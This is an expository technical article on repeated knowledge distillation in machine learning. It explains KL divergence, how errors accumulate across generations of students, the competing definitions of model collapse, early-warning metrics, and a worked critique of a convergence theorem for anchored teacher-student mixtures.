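# Repeated distillation from generated teachers: when errors accumulate and when training converges

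## Teachers, students and generations: the terms and the training loop

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. In repeated distillation, each student then becomes a teacher, and its outputs help to train the next student. Each round is called a generation (g). The base teacher is the model at the start of the chain, or the original data if the chain starts from data.

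Students rarely copy their teachers perfectly. Depending on what happens to the errors over successive generations, a chain may stay near its base teacher, settle at some distance from it, or degenerate until its outputs are useless. Researchers have found examples of all three, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in set-up, such as whether the original data stay in the training set after the first generation.

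### Soft labels and sampled text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three words can follow. The base teacher assigns "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1.

A student can learn from this prediction in two ways. It can receive all three probabilities, called soft labels, and adjust its weights until its own probabilities match them. Or it can train on text sampled from the teacher. If the random draw picks "sofa", the student trains on "The cat slept on the sofa" as if a person had written it. A single draw gives the student no information about the other two words. Over many draws the frequencies approach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but in ten draws there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that "roof" never appears, which leaves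 the student with no evidence from those sentences that cats sleep on roofs.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how much the small probabilities matter. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the soft labels for the other digits held enough information about what resembles a 3.

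Hinton and colleagues softened the labels further with a setting they called temperature. A network computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 2, the teacher's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.473, 0.334, 0.193).

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on whole sentences that the teacher generated with beam search. This procedure looks for a highly probable sentence instead of drawing one at random. In the cat example, it would return "mat" every time, so the student's effective target would be (1, 0, 0) however much text the teacher produced.

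Which signal a student gets often depends on access or memory. Many companies do not expose their models' probabilities to outsiders, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out, so outsiders can train students only on the models' text. Even with full access, storing the probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual way to save memory, which is to store only the teacher's few largest probabilities.

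### Measuring how far a student is from its teacher

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher distribution p and a student distribution q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Take a student that gives the three words 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its divergence from the base teacher is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.659 − 0.153 − 0.110 ≈ 0.396 nats,

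a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. If the student gives zero probability to a word that the teacher allows, the divergence is infinite.

We can compare whole models by averaging this number over inputs. *Recursive Meta-Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) uses the notation D(S) for the average KL divergence from the base teacher to a student S. Drift means that D(S) grows over the generations, whether or not the outputs get worse.

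KL divergence depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the cat example, it is 0.396 from teacher to student and 0.365 from student to teacher, but the gap can be much wider. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), it is 1.61 nats one way and 0.64 the other. The larger figure arises when (0.5, 0.5) is the teacher, because the student then gives a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that the teacher gives half the time. The reverse direction mainly penalises answers that the student favours and the teacher does not. The South Korean model Solar Open 2 was trained on the reverse divergence because, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it concentrates the student on the teacher's high-confidence continuations.

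KL divergence also doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the two distributions above, the direct divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) is 1.61 nats. Going through (0.9, 0.1) takes one step of 0.51 and another of 0.14, which add up to only about 0.66. In repeated distillation, a series of small copying errors can therefore leave a student much further from the base teacher than the sum of those errors suggests, and any proof that adds them up needs another justification for doing so.

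### The loop in two steps

Flouro and Chadwick describe a generation as two operations. The first builds a target distribution from the base teacher and the earlier students. In the simplest version the target is a weighted average,

q = α · (base teacher) + (1 − α) · (latest student),

and α is the anchor weight, the share of the original in what the next student has to learn. The second operation fits a new student to q. With α = 0.2, the cat example gives a target of (0.28, 0.46, 0.26). A student that copied it exactly would be 0.23 nats from the base teacher, where its predecessor was 0.40 away; Flouro and Chadwick's main theorem is that this pull works at every generation, given exact copying and a few other assumptions.

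Many papers mix losses instead of distributions. Hinton and colleagues, for instance, trained the student on a weighted sum of two errors, one against the soft labels and one against the correct answers. At temperature 1, mixing losses is equivalent to mixing distributions, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes, because the usual training loss is linear in its target. The weight on the correct answers is then also an anchor weight, with human labels as the anchor.

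Most of the loops in the literature differ in how they build the target.

| Loop | What the next student trains on | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Only the latest student's outputs | Zero |
| Fixed share | The latest outputs and the original, in constant proportion | α in every generation |
| Accumulation | The original data and all outputs so far | Shrinks, but never reaches zero |
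| Filtered outputs | Outputs that pass a check or score well, with or without original data | Depends on the design |

The first three are mixtures, and *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) covers them with one formula that gives a weight to the original distribution and to each earlier model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) start from a similar mixture in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their theorems they set the share of original data to zero, which is replacement, but in one of their language-model experiments they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

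People easily confuse accumulation with keeping a fixed share of original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added as much generated text to the training set in each generation as there was original text. The tenth model's training set is therefore one-tenth original and the hundredth's one-hundredth. The anchor weight falls towards zero, but no text is removed, and the early generated text comes from models that were still close to the source. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that accumulation is also more realistic, since developers do not delete their data after each model. They add that the literature uses "model collapse" in eight different senses.

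Filtering can produce a target that no mixture of earlier distributions can. If a checker rejects every sentence containing "roof", the target becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0), and the new information comes from the checker. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) puts such verifiers in the same class as fresh real data because both bring in information from outside the loop. Fresh data also differ from reused old data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) recounts an earlier comparison in which only the loop with newly collected real data avoided degradation.

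### An original model or original data

The "original" used as the anchor can be either the base teacher model or the human data it learned from. D(S) measures distance from the base teacher, which may be wrong.

Suppose people continue the sentence with "mat" 50% of the time, "sofa" 20% and "roof" 30%. A student that exactly copies the base teacher's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has D(S) = 0, a perfect score, but is still 0.16 nats from the truth. A student that matched the true (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) would have a D(S) of 0.12 and would count as having drifted.

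Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a cleaner case, in which the true rule contains a factor that the teacher cannot represent. As that factor gets stronger, the student's error in copying the teacher does not change, but its error against the true rule rises steadily, so measuring only the copying error would not reveal the problem. They studied a small, stylised network with a single round of distillation, but a longer chain that relies only on the same teacher has no better source of information about the missing factor.

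Human data are also limited as an anchor because they are a finite sample, usually with one continuation per context, and cover only the collected contexts. A base teacher can supply soft labels for any input, including text that a student has just generated.

### How a student misses its target

In the second step, the student does not fit even a well-chosen target exactly. The per-generation error, ε, is the KL divergence from the target to the distribution the student learned. Shumailov and colleagues trace such errors to finite samples, models that cannot express the target, and the learning procedure. The last of these can usefully be split into regularisation and imperfect optimisation.

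A student trained on a finite sample of its teacher's text fits the frequencies in that sample, which may be missing some rare outputs. This sampling error vanishes as the sample grows. Soft labels remove the noise from sampling the teacher's prediction on each input, but the student still trains on a finite number of inputs.

Limited capacity means that no setting of the student's weights reproduces the target. Shumailov and colleagues use the example of a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. They observe that, without the other errors, this error occurs only in the first generation, because each later bell curve can copy the previous one exactly. This holds under replacement, but if the loop mixes the original data back in, every target has two humps again and the error recurs in each generation.

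Regularisation deliberately stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights or ending training early. It tends to change the model in the same direction in each generation. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, expect early stopping to make each successive student less confident in the correct answer than its teacher.

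Imperfect optimisation is the most surprising item, because it persists even when an exact solution exists. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student with the same architecture as its teacher, so the teacher's own weights would have reproduced its outputs exactly. After 5,000 passes through the data, at least ten times the usual number, the student's top choice matched the teacher's on only 83.3% of the training images.

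### From compression to born-again networks

Researchers used distillation before it had that name. Breiman and Shang trained single decision trees to imitate ensembles of trees in 1996, Bucilă and colleagues compressed an ensemble of neural networks into one network in 2006, and Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones in 2014. Hinton and colleagues named the method in their 2015 paper, which also popularised soft labels. In all of this work, the student was simpler than the teacher and was meant to lose as little accuracy as possible.

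In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave the student the same design as the teacher instead of making it smaller. They trained an image classifier, then trained a new network from random weights on the first one's soft labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all four of their DenseNets (a common type of image network) produced students with error rates 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their own. On the easier CIFAR-10, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Further generations helped unevenly. In one chain, the error rate fell from 17.69% to 16.62% and then 16.44%, before rising to 16.72%.

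Stanton and colleagues point out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, so any gain comes from mismatches that improve the student's predictions. Zhang and Sabuncu ran ten generations on CIFAR-100 with no weight on the true labels. Test accuracy generally rose while the predictions grew less confident, so the models improved as they drifted. A single student trained on teacher labels softened with a higher temperature gained more than all ten generations had, with less training.

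These chains had two advantages. The photographs were real in every generation, and only the labels came from a model. Furlanello and colleagues also report that the first teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so their soft labels still nearly always gave the human label the highest probability. In the same researchers' language-model experiments, the teachers fitted the training text far less closely, and the method worked only if the loss also included the original text. With that text included, the test perplexity of their larger model, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell from 71.87 to 68.56.

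### Distillation in current language-model training

Language-model developers now routinely use distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its V4 models by training separate experts for different domains and then merging them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher scores it. Solar Open 2 merged twelve specialists this way, using soft labels over the whole vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another such model, describes seven specialists and a much less detailed signal, which gives the teacher's probability only for each token the student produced.

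One merger of this kind is a single generation. It becomes a chain when the merged model is the starting point for the next set of specialists. Some recipes already include an anchor to keep the student near its starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), for example, adds a frozen copy of the starting model to the panel of teachers. Other methods have no separate teacher. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a single model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher's prompt contains extra information. Each update to the student therefore also updates the teacher.

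## What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight senses of "model collapse" in 28 papers, many of which never defined the term explicitly. Different definitions led researchers to opposite conclusions about an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then rose no further. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues required error to keep growing without limit, so they concluded from the same graph that the chain had avoided collapse.

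### Five outcomes with one name

The first outcome is that variance goes to zero. If each generation's model is a bell curve with variance σ², σ² shrinks until the model produces almost the same output every time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) generalises this to any chain in which a model parameter tends to zero or to a small set of values.

Rare outputs can also vanish while the common ones keep their variety, meaning that the probability the model gives to some set of rare but real outputs tends to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues list separately the case where a model loses a whole mode or blends two modes into one. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as one breed in a collection of dog photographs.

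Other definitions are based on the expected error on real data, R, rather than the shape of the outputs. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a chain collapses if R grows without limit over the generations. Under a stricter standard, a chain collapses if R exceeds R*, the error of a model trained in the same way on equally many real examples. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, also compare R with R*, but they count a chain as collapsed only if the ratio R/R* grows without limit, so a chain whose error settles at twice R* has not collapsed. The criterion in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) is whether the error stays above zero however large the samples are.

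There is no agreed formula for nonsensical or repetitive output. The closest of the eight definitions is the appearance of outputs that the real data do not support. This covers nonsense, but not a model that endlessly repeats one sensible sentence. That counts as lost variance, because the real data do support the sentence.

The remaining definitions are a "catastrophic" rise in error, usually with no threshold given, and a change in the scaling law, which describes how quickly error falls as training data increase. New definitions are still appearing. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) use "collapse" to mean that a statistical procedure picks the wrong input variables because an earlier model labelled its data.

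Two of these outcomes can point in opposite directions in the same system. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, study a chain of bell curves with a known mean. Each generation draws n numbers from the latest curve and uses them to estimate the variance of the next. After g generations, the expected squared error of that estimate is

((1 + 2/n)ᵍ − 1) σ⁴,

where σ² is the original variance. This grows without limit, yet the probability that the variance has fallen below any chosen threshold approaches one. With n = 10 and 50 generations, the average squared error is about 9,100σ⁴, while a typical chain has lost more than 99% of its variance. A few chains whose variance explodes produce the huge average. A developer who runs one chain will almost certainly see the variance shrink.

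If the chain also has to estimate the mean, the mean wanders. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the growing expected error in a bell-curve proof by Shumailov and colleagues to this wandering, not to the vanishing tails. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds that the wandering mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to information loss. The two analyses measure different quantities, so they need not conflict.

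### How these differ from drift and mode collapse

Drift, or growth in D(S), sometimes coincides with growing error. If the base teacher is the real distribution and the error is log loss, the test loss equals D(S) plus a constant, so it rises exactly when D(S) does. If the base teacher is a model, drift and error need not grow together. For example, Zhang and Sabuncu's image classifiers improved as they drifted.

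The other outcomes relate to drift in different ways. Vanishing variance always involves large drift. For example, a bell curve whose standard deviation has shrunk to a tenth of its original value is 47 nats from the original. Vanishing rare outputs may involve very little drift. If an output's probability falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million and the other probabilities rise proportionally to compensate, D(S) is only 0.006 nats. A chain with a constant excess error may have stopped drifting. A student that switched from English to French would have drifted very far without writing any nonsense.

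Mode collapse is an older term for a failure within a single training run. A generative adversarial network, which is trained to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, may end up producing only a few kinds of image even though all its training images are real. The result can look identical to a lost mode or a loss of variance in a chain, so researchers need to check the first generation. If a cluster is missing from generation 10, recursion caused the loss only if generation 1 still had the cluster. The same check is needed for growing error and nonsense, since a badly trained first model can have a high error or write nonsense before any recursion starts.

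*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting and neural collapse. Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an old one. Neural collapse is a regular geometric pattern in the last layer of a well-trained classifier, and is often beneficial.

### One chain, several verdicts

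Suppose that one in 1,000 real documents is about a rare disease. The first model in a chain has a loss of 2.500 nats per token on ordinary documents and 4.0 on those about the disease. By the tenth generation, the model has almost stopped writing about the disease, and its loss on real documents about it has risen to 9.0. Its loss on ordinary documents has improved slightly, to 2.495, and the ordinary documents it writes are as varied as before. If all documents are equally long, the average loss is 2.5015 in both generations. Suppose the average stays there in later generations.

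| Definition of collapse | Has this chain collapsed? |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in average error | No |
| Any rise above training on real data | No, if the first model is the comparison |
| Average error grows without limit | No |
| Variance tends to zero | No |
| Scaling law changes | Unknown without runs on several amounts of data |
| A mode disappears or blends with another | Yes, if the disease documents form a cluster of their own |
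| Rare real outputs disappear | Yes |
| Unsupported outputs appear | No |

The second verdict could easily change. If the tenth model trained on ten times as much text as the first, a model trained on the same amount of real text might reach a loss of 2.4, and the chain would then count as collapsed.

Schaeffer and colleagues did a similar exercise for linear regression. When the original data stay in the training set, the error levels off at about 1.64 times the first model's. This counts as collapse under only two of the eight definitions: any rise in error and a changed scaling law.

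Counting the disease documents would reveal the loss in the example, but counts can also be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of which were bags. Each generation learned from 72 fresh real images and 56 generated images with added noise. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original value. The noise had made the classifier mistake some T-shirts for bags, and had blurred the typical bags. The researchers define collapse as a typical-bag share below half the original at a fixed generation. By that definition, 35% of their chains collapsed.

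### Are the catastrophic cases realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on conditions no developer would create. Many early studies replaced the old data with newly generated data in each round of training. In practice, developers keep their old data, add to it and filter it better over time. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

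They also consider how long collapse would take. In the simplest model, each generation draws D items from the current distribution, and the frequencies in that sample become the next distribution. Eventually only one output is left, but this takes longer when D is larger. Public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, so they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

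That estimate is for total collapse. In the same simple model, an output with a probability of 1/D has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and once absent it never returns. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real chains will lose rare data and modes, but say nobody knows how many or how fast.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, reply that this milder loss is serious enough. They expect models to become narrow long before they produce gibberish, so the harm would come in the middle generations, when the text is still fluent enough to influence people. A quadrillion tokens also doesn't help a language that has very little text of its own, because generated text can more easily outweigh the real text.

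They have little experimental evidence. In a test they call preliminary, they measured how well GPT-2, an English-centred model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages. Adding generated sentences shifted the results most for the less common languages, but this is weak evidence about current multilingual models. Their stronger argument is the arithmetic of rare outputs. The two groups largely agree on that arithmetic but differ over how much alarm it justifies.

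### Silent collapse as an early warning

If average loss can hide damage, other measurements might reveal it sooner. *Silent Collapse* (Zhipeng Zhang, 2026) proposes several. Its title refers to a chain that is narrowing and becoming harder to repair while its loss, perplexity or accuracy holds steady or improves.

The main measure is entropy, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. In the cat example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90 nats, and the more confident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has 0.11. The second measure is representation change, the squared distance between the average internal activations of two successive generations on the same prompts, relative to their size. The third is tail coverage, the share of rare classes to which a classifier still gives a probability above some threshold. For language, Zhang uses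 the share of tokens that belong to rare types. In the paper, only entropy and representation change count as robust warnings. In many of its image runs, tail coverage fell later than entropy.

Zhang ran five chains of a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Zhang counted a warning when entropy fell below half its starting value or, in ambiguous cases, when representation change gave a signal. Collapse counted as visible when perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and did not later recover. The median warning came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five chains, but the quartiles (4 to 6 for the warning, 6 to 6 for the collapse) imply that at least one chain gave no advance warning. The planned schedule also removed the last original text from training in generation 4, which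 anyone running the chain would know without a monitor.

A second experiment, with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, allows a closer check. Each cell gives entropy, then perplexity.

| Generation | Unregulated chain | Chain with 10% original text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07, 25.7 | 2.15, 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12, 25.2 | 1.71, 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 |
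| 7 | 0.87, 130.0 | 1.98, 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 |

In the unregulated chain, entropy first falls below half its starting value in generation 4, when perplexity has already more than doubled from its low. This warning looks early only because the threshold for collapse is so high that the chain does not cross it until generation 7. A threshold of a 5% rise in perplexity would have detected trouble in generation 3. In the other chain, entropy triggers the warning in generation 2, but this is a false alarm by Zhang's own criteria, because perplexity never goes above 34.0 and ends lower than it began.

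Entropy fell in the first two generations of the unregulated chain while perplexity improved, as the theory predicts. But entropy also fell, from 3.48 to 2.46, in a chain that stayed healthy throughout, so a moderate fall may just reflect learning. Representation change is also ambiguous, because it shrinks whenever successive models become more alike, including when a chain converges safely.

The claim that chains become harder to repair rests on one TinyStories chain. Zhang took models from four generations and briefly trained each on data with 0.5% real text. Perplexity was then 63.9 for generation 2, 57.3 for generation 4, 92.0 for generation 6 and 123.9 for generation 8. The generation 4 model, from around the time of the typical warning, recovered better than the generation 2 model. With 10% real text and more training, all four ended between 37 and 41.

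Zhang also built a controller that reduces the share of generated text when entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five TinyStories chains, with a final perplexity of 11.9 and an average anchor weight of α = 0.73. A randomly shuffled schedule did about as well, at 11.6, and a constant α = 0.73 did better, at 10.9. The extra original text explains the benefit, and the experiments give no evidence that timing the adjustments by entropy helped. Zhang argues that a controller would be more useful where conditions change, but did not test this.

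Zhang, Du and Luhan instead forecast how many chains will collapse within six generations by measuring how a model responds to a single generation of training. For their clothing images, the forecasts missed the observed rates by 3.1 percentage points on average. In two-dimensional tests, the error was 16.4 points for one standard image-generation method, because its outliers built up over the generations and its response changed.

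### What a report of collapse should state

Readers need to know the anchor weight in each generation, the amount of data, whether each student starts from scratch or from its predecessor's weights, and the sampling settings. For example, Zhang generated the TinyStories text at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely words, which removes rare outputs before any student trains on them.

A claim of collapse should state the comparison model, whether that is the first generation or a model trained on the same amount of real data. It should also report average error alongside at least one metric for rare cases and one for variety. Xie and Hu suggest entropy, the number of distinct word sequences and performance on rare subjects.

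Finally, a report should give the number of generations and of independent chains, and show the individual results next to the average. An experiment with six or ten generations can show that a model has got worse, but not whether its error would grow without limit. A developer may not be able to predict the next three generations from a proof about infinitely many.

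## Why mixing in the original teacher makes the loop converge

In January 2026, Flouro and Chadwick published a theorem about the weighted-average target described earlier. If p is the base teacher's distribution for a given input and s is the latest student's, the target is

q = αp + (1 − α)s,

and if the next student matches q exactly, then

D(next student) ≤ (1 − α) · D(latest student).

With α = 0.3, every generation removes at least 30% of the remaining divergence from the base teacher.

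### A one-line proof

The proof needs one property of KL divergence, which is convexity in its second argument. The divergence from p to a weighted average of two distributions is never larger than the weighted average of the two separate divergences. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives this result for a whole family of measures that includes KL divergence. Applied to the target, it says that

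KL(p‖q) ≤ α KL(p‖p) + (1 − α) KL(p‖s) = (1 − α) KL(p‖s),

because KL(p‖p) is zero. The inequality holds on every input, so it also holds for the average over inputs, D.

Over g generations the factors multiply, so D converges geometrically and is at most (1 − α)ᵍ times its starting value. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 13 generations with α = 0.3 and 44 with α = 0.1.

The chain can converge only to a fixed point, which is a student s that the loop reproduces unchanged. Such a student satisfies s = αp + (1 − α)s, where p is the base teacher. This simplifies to αs = αp, so if α is above zero, the only solution is s = p. If α is zero, every distribution is a fixed point because the loop copies each student exactly.

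*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) states the same inequality and adds that KL(p‖q) is at most ln(1/α) for any student, because the target gives every output at least α times the probability that the base teacher gives it. Flouro and Chadwick assume that all models give every output some probability, and they guarantee convergence only when the starting divergence is finite. This bound makes both conditions unnecessary for this kind of mixture. In the cat example, a student with the distribution (0, 0.6, 0.4) gives "mat" zero probability, so its divergence from the base teacher is infinite. With α = 0.3, its successor's divergence is 0.45 nats.

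*DistiLLM* (2024) uses the divergence from a teacher to a teacher–student mixture, called skew KL, as a training loss. The cap helps there too, because a word to which the student assigns almost no probability can no longer produce an enormous loss.

### Gaps in the published proof

Flouro and Chadwick's own proof takes a less direct route. They first drop the base teacher's share from the target, which leaves the bound

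D(next student) ≤ D(latest student) − ln(1 − α).

The last term, including its minus sign, is positive, so this bound allows the divergence to grow. With α = 0.3, it allows D to rise from 0.396 to 0.753. The bound also gets looser as the anchor gets stronger, and it is infinite at α = 1, even though the next student would then be identical to the base teacher. Flouro and Chadwick then state the correct bound and attribute it to another standard result, the log-sum inequality, without writing out the step. The inequality does imply the bound, and the missing step is easy to supply.

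A more serious problem is the scope of the theorem. Flouro and Chadwick state it for any method of building targets that satisfies five axioms. They prove it for the mixture above and say that the argument extends to the rest. The axiom that is supposed to guarantee anchoring requires that, for some reference distribution r and every output i,

min(qᵢ, pᵢ) ≥ α · min(rᵢ, pᵢ).

Because r is unrestricted, we can choose r = q. The same minimum then appears on both sides, so the inequality holds for any α up to 1. Every possible target therefore satisfies it, including a copy of the latest student with no contribution from the base teacher.

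The other four axioms do not fix this. The target 0.3p + 0.7u, where u gives all three words the same probability, satisfies all five axioms because it is a valid distribution with no zeros, changes smoothly with its inputs, and moves closer to the base teacher as the anchor weight rises. The first student to learn it has the distribution (0.413, 0.323, 0.263), which is 0.104 nats from the base teacher, and every later student has the same distribution. Even a chain that began with a perfect copy of the base teacher would move to this distribution. Flouro and Chadwick remark that the factor 1 − α applies whatever distribution fills the rest of the target, but this example contradicts them. The theorem holds if the rest of the target is the latest student, but it is false for the general class.

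If the targets can also include older students, the result depends on the weights. If the non-anchor share always goes to the first student, the chain stops changing after one generation, at 0.175 nats from the base teacher in the cat example with α = 0.3. If that share is an equal average of all the students so far, the chain still converges, but slowly. After ten generations it is 0.052 nats from the base teacher, compared with 0.0003 nats for a chain that uses only the latest student for that share.

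The paper contains no experiments. Flouro and Chadwick leave them to later work.

### The three-word example, recomputed

Flouro and Chadwick illustrate the theorem with the numbers from the cat example: a base teacher of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a first student of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and α = 0.3. They give the starting divergence as 0.584, but it is 0.396 nats, or 0.571 bits, so the choice of units does not explain the difference. They then multiply their starting figure by 0.7 for each generation, which gives the theorem's upper bound instead of the students' actual divergence.

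With exact copying, the gap between the student's probability for each word and the base teacher's shrinks to exactly 0.7 times its previous size every generation.

| Generation | Student | D(S) in nats | Upper bound from 0.396 | Flouro and Chadwick's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.58 |
| 1 | (0.320, 0.440, 0.240) | 0.175 | 0.277 | not given |
| 2 | (0.404, 0.398, 0.198) | 0.084 | 0.194 | 0.29 |
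| 5 | (0.533, 0.334, 0.134) | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| 10 | (0.589, 0.306, 0.106) | 0.0003 | 0.011 | 0.02 |

The chain converges much faster than the bound requires. D falls by a factor of 0.44 in the first generation, and by between 0.48 and 0.51 in each later one. The reason is that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when two distributions are close:

KL(p‖s) ≈ ½ Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

The expansion also contains terms proportional to the gaps themselves, but they cancel because the gaps sum to zero. Since every gap is multiplied by 1 − α each generation, its square is multiplied by (1 − α)², which is 0.49 here. A chain close to the base teacher therefore needs only about half as many generations as the theorem suggests.

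Flouro and Chadwick compare the anchored chain with an unanchored one that drifts from 0.58 to 1.08 in ten generations. The comparison is uneven because they gave the unanchored chain a copying error of 0.05 per generation and the anchored chain none. Without that error, the unanchored chain would stay at 0.396.

### Averaging logarithms instead of probabilities

The target q is an arithmetic mixture, an ordinary weighted average of probabilities. Many training methods use a geometric mixture instead, which averages the logarithms:

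qᵢ = pᵢ^α · sᵢ^(1 − α) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, so dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging the scores that two language models give to each word, before converting them to probabilities, has the same effect.

This mixture contracts as well. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact equation,

KL(p‖q) = (1 − α) KL(p‖s) + ln Z.

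A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and the arithmetic means add up to 1 across all outputs. Z is therefore at most 1, so ln Z is at most zero and D falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a more general version of this result as a step towards a theorem about learning from preferences. In the cat example, D is 0.197 nats after one generation with the geometric mixture and 0.175 with the arithmetic one. By the tenth generation, it is 0.0003 with either mixture.

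The two mixtures can differ much more than this. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of combining (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) with equal weights. The geometric mixture is about (0.03, 0.97), while the arithmetic one is about (0.25, 0.75). The geometric mixture is pulled toward the more confident model, even when that model is the one that needs correcting. When the base teacher is the confident model, the geometric mixture is much closer to it, at 0.027 nats against 0.28 for the arithmetic one. When the student is the confident model, the arithmetic mixture is closer to the base teacher, at 0.14 nats against 1.06.

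A geometric mixture cannot restore an output that the student has lost completely. If the student gives "roof" a probability of zero, the product is also zero, whatever probability the base teacher gives it, and D stays infinite in all later generations. An arithmetic mixture restores the word immediately, which is a strong reason to average probabilities in a chain that has started to lose rare outputs.

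A developer may end up with either mixture without building one explicitly, by training on a weighted average of the losses against the base teacher and the previous student. The order of the distributions in the KL divergence determines which mixture results. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, restates two classical identities that show this. The distribution with the lowest weighted average divergence from several fixed distributions is their arithmetic mixture if the fixed distributions come first, as in the ordinary KL divergence, and their geometric mixture if they come second, as in the reverse divergence.

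### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each student reproduces its target perfectly, but real students don't. Under this assumption, no new errors arise after the first student, so the anchor only has to remove the initial error. Most people want an anchor because each generation adds its own errors, and that case needs a separate argument.

The anchor weight can vary between generations, and some generations can have no anchor. With exact copying, a generation without an anchor leaves D unchanged. The chain still converges to the base teacher if the sum of the anchor weights grows without limit as generations are added. If the weights shrink too quickly, the chain stops short of it. For example, if α starts at 0.3 and halves in each generation, the cat chain levels off at about 0.09 nats. If α is instead 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gaps shrink to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4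 of their original size, and the chain converges.

Soft labels give the student the full target probabilities, which a finite number of samples can only approximate. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that a model training on its own samples moves at random, although its average movement is zero.

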